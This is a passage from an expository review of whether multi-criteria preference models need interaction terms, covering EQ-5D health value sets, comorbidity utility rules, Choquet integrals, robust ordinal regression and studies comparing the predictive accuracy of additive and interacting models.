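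The US value set for the original version of the EQ-5D includes interactions. *US valuation of the EQ-5D health states* (2005) reports a study in which a sample of US adults each valued 13 health states by trading years of life for better health. The chosen formula, D1, has terms for departures from perfect health and for the effect of having problems on several dimensions. Its average error was 0.025, and seven errors were larger than 0.05.

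Whether such terms conflict with preferential independence depends on their form. Suppose a formula adds the losses from all problems, then subtracts 0.05 from the total if the person has problems on at least two dimensions. The loss is 0.30 for severe pain, 0.20 for moderate pain, 0.13 for moderate anxiety, and 0.10 for a mobility problem.

| State | Loss without a mobility problem | Loss with a mobility problem |
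|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Moderate pain and moderate anxiety | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The second state is better without the mobility problem and worse with it, so this formula violates preferential independence. The interaction in the Health Utilities Index never causes such a reversal, because that formula multiplies positive terms. But a reversal in a fitted formula is only a prediction, and to confirm it researchers would have to ask people to choose between the two states, once with the mobility problem and once without.

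Many newer value sets have no interactions, including some whose developers call them multiplicative. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, used interviews with 1,237 people. Their formula has one weight for each dimension and one factor for each level of severity. The weight for pain is 0.391 and the factor for severe problems is 0.775, so severe pain costs 0.391 × 0.775, or 0.303. For someone who cannot wash or dress, has severe problems with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety, the value is

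1 − (0.206 + 0.179 × 0.775 + 0.391 × 0.317 + 0.472 × 0.152) = 0.460.

The formula multiplies within each dimension and then adds the losses across dimensions, so severe pain lowers the value of a health state by 0.303 whether or not the person can walk. "Multiplicative" here refers to the assumption that levels are spaced in the same proportions on every dimension, which reduces the number of coefficients from 20 to 8. In the Health Utilities Index, by contrast, severe pain lowers the value less if the person cannot walk.

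The Norwegian formula predicted the average values of 86 states well, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.058. This error is not comparable with the American one, because the states and methods were different. Garratt and colleagues compared only formulas that add across dimensions, so their results can't show whether an interaction would have improved the predictions. The value sets for Denmark and Sweden and the newer American one have the same limitation, however many people took part, because they all use 20 separate coefficients and so assume independence.

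### Having two diseases at once

Researchers who measure the health of whole populations need values for people with several diseases. A common rule is to multiply the values for the separate diseases. Flanagan, McIntosh and colleagues (2006), in *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions*, tested it with a Canadian survey of 131,535 people, using Health Utilities Index scores. People with none of the listed conditions had an average score of 0.94, so they divided all other averages by 0.94 to isolate the effect of the diseases. They then fitted the formula

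value of both = s × value of the first × value of the second

to 278 pairs of conditions. The best estimate of s was 0.99, close to the value of 1 that simple multiplication requires. They got 0.99 again for people with three conditions, and for both two and three conditions in a later survey.

Adding the losses would have predicted the survey results almost as well as multiplying did, so the results are not strong support for multiplying. Most people who had two conditions had mild ones. Arthritis and back problems, for example, each have a value of 0.94. For people with both, multiplying gives 0.884 and adding the losses gives 0.880, while the actual average was 0.83. The two rules differ by less than 0.004 for all of the 20 most common pairs. The choice of rule matters for severe conditions, such as the effects of a stroke (0.74) and dementia (0.48). Together these would give 0.36 by multiplication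 and 0.22 by addition, but a household survey includes few people who have both.

Flanagan and colleagues also report that the formula explains 99% of the variation. Because the formula has no constant term, this figure measures variation from zero, not from the average. By the same measure, predicting 0.94 for each of the 20 most common pairs would explain more than 99%.

The survey also did not test anyone's preferences about having two diseases. Respondents described their own hearing, pain and so on, and the Health Utilities Index formula turned the descriptions into scores. Because the formula multiplies across dimensions, two mild diseases that affect different dimensions will get a combined score close to the product of their separate scores, whatever the respondents would have chosen. The results are useful for predicting average scores, but they are not evidence for or against preferential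 independence.

### Health and money

Economists also ask whether an extra $1,000 is worth as much to someone who is ill as to someone who is well. It may be worth less if illness prevents travel, or more if it pays for help at home. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo report in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* that almost all studies of health-related insurance and lifetime saving assume no difference. They attribute this to a lack of evidence, not to agreement that the assumption is true. In their calculations, even a moderate difference could substantially change how much health insurance a person should have. Such a difference would violate additive independence, but someone who prefers more money both when ill and when well can still satisfy preferential independence.

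## Whether interactions can be learned from limited judgements

A model with interactions helps only if an analyst can estimate its parameters from the answers a person can give. When those answers are few or inconsistent, the estimated interactions may reflect which questions were asked rather than the person's preferences, and an additive model may better predict the person's next choice.

### Counting the unknowns

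Suppose options have ten dimensions, all scored on a common scale. A weighted sum has ten weights that add up to 1, so the analyst has to find nine. A two-additive capacity, which limits interactions to pairs, adds an unknown for each of the 45 pairs, for a total of 54. A general capacity has 1,022 weights to find, one for every group of dimensions except the empty group and the full one. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls this hardly feasible.

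Suppose the examiner marks students out of 20 in mathematics, physics and literature. To find a single weight, the analyst could ask her what equal mark in all three subjects would be as good as 20 in mathematics and 0 in the others. If she says 9, mathematics alone has a weight of 9/20, or 0.45. Each answer determines one weight, so ten subjects would take 54 answers even if only pairs of subjects could interact. Few examiners could say much about a student with full marks in one subject and 0 in the other nine.

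Interactions are also harder to estimate than weights. The interaction between mathematics and physics is their joint weight minus their two separate weights, so it combines the errors in three answers. If each weight has a standard error of 0.05, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.09. If the true interaction were 0.10, the analyst would then get its sign wrong about one time in eight.

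If people rate whole options instead, and the analyst fits a model by least squares, there is a rough break-even point. Adding q interactions to the model removes the error from ignoring them, which has some variance B, but estimating them from n ratings adds an error of about qσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings. The interactions therefore improve predictions only if

n > qσ²/B.

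Suppose interactions account for 5% of the variance in a person's true values, and the noise variance is a quarter of the total variance in those values. Estimating all 45 pairwise interactions is then worthwhile only with more than 225 ratings. If the analyst knew in advance which single pair of dimensions produced the entire 5%, the threshold would be 5 ratings, fewer than it takes to fit a sum over ten dimensions.

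### Opposite interactions that fit the same answers

The examiner prefers student B to A and student C to D, and no additive model can reproduce both preferences. *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model* (Mayag and Bouyssou, 2019) lists nine capacities that fit them. The table applies two of these capacities to the four students and two new ones, J and K.

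| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | First capacity | Second capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 | 9.10 | 13.77 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 9 | 9.70 | 14.00 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 | 7.75 | 11.33 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 9 | 7.25 | 10.30 |
| J | 15 | 15 | 5 | 8.50 | 12.85 |
| K | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

The first capacity gives mathematics a weight of 0, physics 0.25 and the two together 0.35. Their interaction is +0.10, which would make them complementary. The second capacity gives weights of 0.685, 0.73 and 0.785, so the interaction is −0.63, which would make the two subjects largely redundant. Both capacities rank the first four students as the examiner does, but the first puts K above J and the second reverses that order.

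Mayag and Bouyssou call an interaction necessary if it has the same sign in every capacity that fits the answers. A linear programme checks this by finding the smallest and largest values the interaction can take. For the examiner's mathematics and physics, these are −1 and 0.5, so the sign is not determined. Her two answers exclude only a quarter of the index's possible range, which runs from −1 to 1. They show only that there is some interaction among the three subjects.

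An analyst can never prove from strict preferences that two dimensions do not interact. If a capacity without an interaction fits the answers, it gives different values to any two options that the person has ranked. The analyst can then add an interaction too small to change any of these rankings, and the new capacity fits just as well.

*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes identifiability, in its abstract, as the existence of a question for which two different parameter settings imply different answers. The choice between J and K is such a question for the two capacities in the table. Mayag and Bouyssou cite Timonin's proof that the capacity becomes unique when the options vary continuously and the preferences over all of them fit the model. So the difficulty depends on how many answers are available and how precise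 they are, and asking more questions can reduce it.

Additive models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In an example from *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023), someone ranks four items from worst to best. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. The worst and best items together beat the middle two by 6 to 5 under the first set of values but lose 6 to 7 under the second.

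### Fewer and smaller interactions

Limiting interactions to pairs reduces the unknowns from 1,022 to 54 but may exclude the interaction that matters. Gilbert and colleagues describe a person who likes four items singly and in pairs, but finds the first three together worse than nothing. A model limited to pairs can't represent these preferences, because the person prefers each pair to either item in it, which in such a model would make the three together better than nothing. Five parameters are enough, one value for each item and one penalty for the trio, whereas a model with every interaction among up to three items has 14.

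Analysts can also have a computer choose the interactions by minimising the model's misfit to the answers plus a penalty for the number or size of the interactions. The penalty discourages overfitting, in which a flexible model reproduces errors in past answers and predicts new ones badly.

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, penalise both the bends in each function and the number of criteria. They also look for every set of criteria that can reproduce a person's answers but could not if any criterion were removed, and call a criterion "core" if it belongs to all these sets. Their model is additive, and they illustrate it with the choice of a green supplier, so their work doesn't show whether interactions improve predictions. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured*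 (2020) applies a similar idea to interactions. It finds the smallest set of interacting pairs that fits the person's answers, and notes that more than one set can usually fit them.

This happens with the examiner. Two formulas with a single interaction each are

0.3M + 0.325P + 0.275L + 0.1 min(M, L);

0.3M + 0.275P + 0.325L + 0.1 max(M, P).

Both models put B ahead of A and C ahead of D, each by 0.1. Mathematics and literature are complementary in the first model, while mathematics and physics are redundant in the second. The interactions are equally large, so a penalty on their number or size favors neither model.

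Even the size of the interaction comes from the analyst, because the examiner's preferences are compatible with an interaction arbitrarily close to zero. If the analyst requires each preferred student to lead by at least 0.1, the smallest interaction that fits is 0.1. Requiring a lead of 0.2 raises that minimum to 0.2.

### Keeping every model that fits

Robust ordinal regression keeps all the models that fit the person's answers and reports only the conclusions on which those models agree. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Słowiński, 2007) describes the method for additive models. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) reports extensions to models with bonuses and penalties and to the Choquet integral.

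The person first compares a few options they know well. They do not have to rank all of them and can leave out any comparison they are unsure about.

The analyst next uses a linear programme, as in the test for additivity, to check whether any model fits the answers. If none does, Figueira and colleagues suggest allowing more bends in the functions, asking the person to revise some answers, or accepting models that reproduce the answers only approximately. An analyst who suspects a real interaction could instead use a model that includes it.

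If some models fit, the programme finds the smallest and largest values of V(x) − V(y) across those models for each pair of options x and y. Option x is necessarily at least as good as y if the smallest value is zero or more, and possibly at least as good if only the largest is. After seeing the results, the person can add or change answers. A new answer can only remove models, so the necessary conclusions accumulate unless the person withdraws an earlier answer.

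The table shows the results for three pairs of students if the analyst keeps every two-additive capacity that fits the examiner's two preferences. Marks are for mathematics, physics and literature, in that order.

| First student | Second student | Lead of the first student | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 11, 9 | 18, 13, 7 | between 0 and 2 | the first is better |
| 12, 11, 9 | 12, 13, 7 | between −1 and 2 | none |
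| 11, 11, 11 | 15, 15, 5 | between −4 and 6 | none |

The students in the first pair have the same marks as B and A except in mathematics, and under any capacity the first student's lead equals B's lead over A. The method therefore extends the examiner's preference to new students without assuming which subjects interact. If she now says she prefers the first student in the last row, the lead in the middle row narrows to between −0.2 and 2, so either student in that row could still be ahead.

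Predicting a preference only when all the models that fit the judgements agree leaves some pairs of options without a prediction, and a richer model can leave more. The additive models are a special case of the interacting ones, so if some of them fit, allowing interactions can only enlarge the set of models that must agree. Gilbert and colleagues compromise by consulting only the simplest models that fit. They make no prediction when these disagree, because they consider no prediction better than a wrong one. They also mention an older rule, from Charnetski and Soland, that favours whichever option wins under the larger share of the parameter values that fit. This rule can settle more pairs, but a large share of the possible parameter values is not evidence that the person's own values are among them.

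### Accuracy on new cases

In *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) compared additive and interacting models that sort options into ordered classes, such as poor, fair and good. They split each of nine public data sets into five parts, fitted the models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model classified correctly. UTADIS is an established method for fitting additive models.

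| Data | Cases | UTADIS | New additive | New with interactions | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Den Bosch houses | 120 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Computer processors | 209 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 92.7 |
| Breast cancer | 278 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 72.9 |
| Car fuel economy | 392 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Employee selection | 488 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.4 |
| Mammograms | 830 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 87.5 | 86.3 |
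| Employee acceptance | 1,000 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Lecturer evaluation | 1,000 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 92.2 |

Adding interactions raised the new method's accuracy on every data set, by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points and 2.3 on average. Replacing UTADIS with the new additive method, which has no interactions, raised it slightly more, by 2.9 points on average. The Choquet integral was more accurate than the new additive method on five data sets and less accurate on four. Liu and colleagues attribute the Choquet integral's weaker results to the common scale, which they built by assuming that the value functions had the same form on every criterion.

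The reported gain from interactions is probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues report the most accurate variant for each data set, and the interacting model had two variants while the additive model had one. Several of the data sets also do not concern preferences, such as the one on cars' fuel economy. The gains were larger, between 2.1 and 4.0 points, on the three sets about employees and lecturers, which are closer to human judgements. But these sets have 488 to 1,000 cases and only four criteria, which is far more information per parameter than one person would supply for a single decision.

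Liu and colleagues also studied the Polish science ministry's sorting of 993 research units into four classes, using four criteria. The best variant with interactions scored 2.6 points higher than the best additive one for exact sciences and engineering, 1.6 higher for life sciences and 0.4 higher for the humanities and social sciences. The difference was close to zero for the arts and for units that spanned several fields.

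Liu and colleagues let each criterion interact with at most one other, to keep the computation manageable. With four criteria there are 25 possible patterns of positive and negative interactions, and with eight there are 5,937. Fitting the model with interactions took about 50 seconds with four criteria and 17 minutes with eight, while the additive model took about 20 seconds in both cases.

With very few examples, the method used to fit an additive model can affect accuracy as much as interactions did in these tests. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, fitted additive models to as few as 20 examples. On a university ranking with five criteria, minimising squared errors instead of absolute ones improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 points when the examples had no mistakes. When 10% of the examples were wrong by two or more classes,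 minimising squared errors reduced accuracy by up to 9.2 points. An analyst who switches to an interacting model after 20 answers could easily mistake an effect of the fitting method for an effect of the interactions.

Much larger models with interactions can be fitted when data are plentiful. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) builds two-additive Choquet integrals into a neural network that classifies images. Another model first scores how well each image matches concepts such as "muzzle" or "tail", and the integrals combine the scores. The number of weights in each integral is the square of the number of concepts, which gives 51,076 weights for the 226 concepts in a set of bird photographs. A penalty during training discourages interactions. The network ranked first or second for accuracy on all four main data sets, though it identified the correct species, out of 200, in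 only 34.2% of the bird photographs, against 35.8% for the best competitor. The experiment shows that computers can fit these integrals at scale. Because the labels record what an image shows rather than what someone prefers, it leaves open whether a few answers would reveal how one person's preferences interact.

### Simulated and real decision makers

A simulation's results depend on the preferences researchers build into it. Zhou, Piao and colleagues note that the rules behind the university ranking and their additive simulation belong to the family of models they fitted. A real person's preferences may not follow any value function.

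In *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal, who repeatedly chose one of three vehicles. The buyers' answers were often inconsistent. No value function can fit intransitive choices, even with interactions. Additive functions still reproduced the buyers' choices with a fairly small error, but this was measured on the choices used to fit the functions, so it may understate the error on new ones. In a separate, more detailed task, the functions matched the buyers' preferences better after an extra step that made the weights less extreme. Dias and colleagues did not fit a model with interactions, so we cannot tell from their results whether one would have done better.

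Barbati, Greco and Lami (2023), in *A new Ordinal Regression procedure for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, used a Choquet integral with a real decision maker, the president of a cooperative that owns an ecovillage near Turin. He ranked complete plans for the village by arranging cards, which also let him show how much better one plan was than another. A computer fitted the integral to his ranking and proposed new plans for him to judge, and the procedure was to continue until he was satisfied. His satisfaction with a plan would be a good reason to adopt it, but would not confirm the estimated interactions, because an additive model might have led to the same plan.

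### Understanding and correcting an interaction

*Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) calls it meaningless to ask people for all the parameters of a two-additive model directly, because there are too many and they are hard to interpret. In its method, people instead compare options, say which criteria matter more, or say whether two criteria interact positively or negatively. The last kind of judgement still requires some understanding of interactions, which people may confuse with correlations.

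Estimated interactions can also change with the form of the model. For the Polish humanities and social science units, Liu and colleagues fitted one version that multiplies levels and another that mainly uses the lower of two levels. The best accuracies of the two versions were 96.0% and 95.9%, respectively.

| Version | Interactions found |
|---|---|
| Product | Negative between scientific activity and material effects; negative between scientific potential and other effects |
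| Minimum | Positive between scientific activity and other effects; negative between scientific potential and material effects |

The two versions have no interacting pair in common, and the weight of scientific activity is 0.67 in the first and 0.42 in the second. They predict almost equally well, but a research unit deciding whether to invest in its weaker criteria would reach different conclusions depending on which version it used.

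Kazmierczak and colleagues let users make one simple kind of correction without retraining the network. If a concept should not affect the result, users set every weight that involves it, including its interaction weights, to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In a test with bird photographs where the background was misleading, removing the background concepts raised accuracy for the worst-affected group of images from 47% to 68%, though with a margin of about 10 points either way. But this correction removes a concept altogether, whereas the examiner would want to keep all three subjects and correct how they combine.

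The examiner can do that by comparing students, without interpreting an interaction index. Suppose the analyst is unsure which of the two formulas with a single interaction is better. One student has 18 in mathematics and 6 in each of the other subjects, and another has 10 in everything. The first formula, in which mathematics and literature are complementary, gives the specialist 9.6 and the balanced student 10. The second, in which mathematics and physics are redundant, gives them 10.8 and 10. The examiner's choice between these students rules out one formula. If the remaining formula ranks other students in a way she finds strange, she can say so and the analyst can fit the model again.
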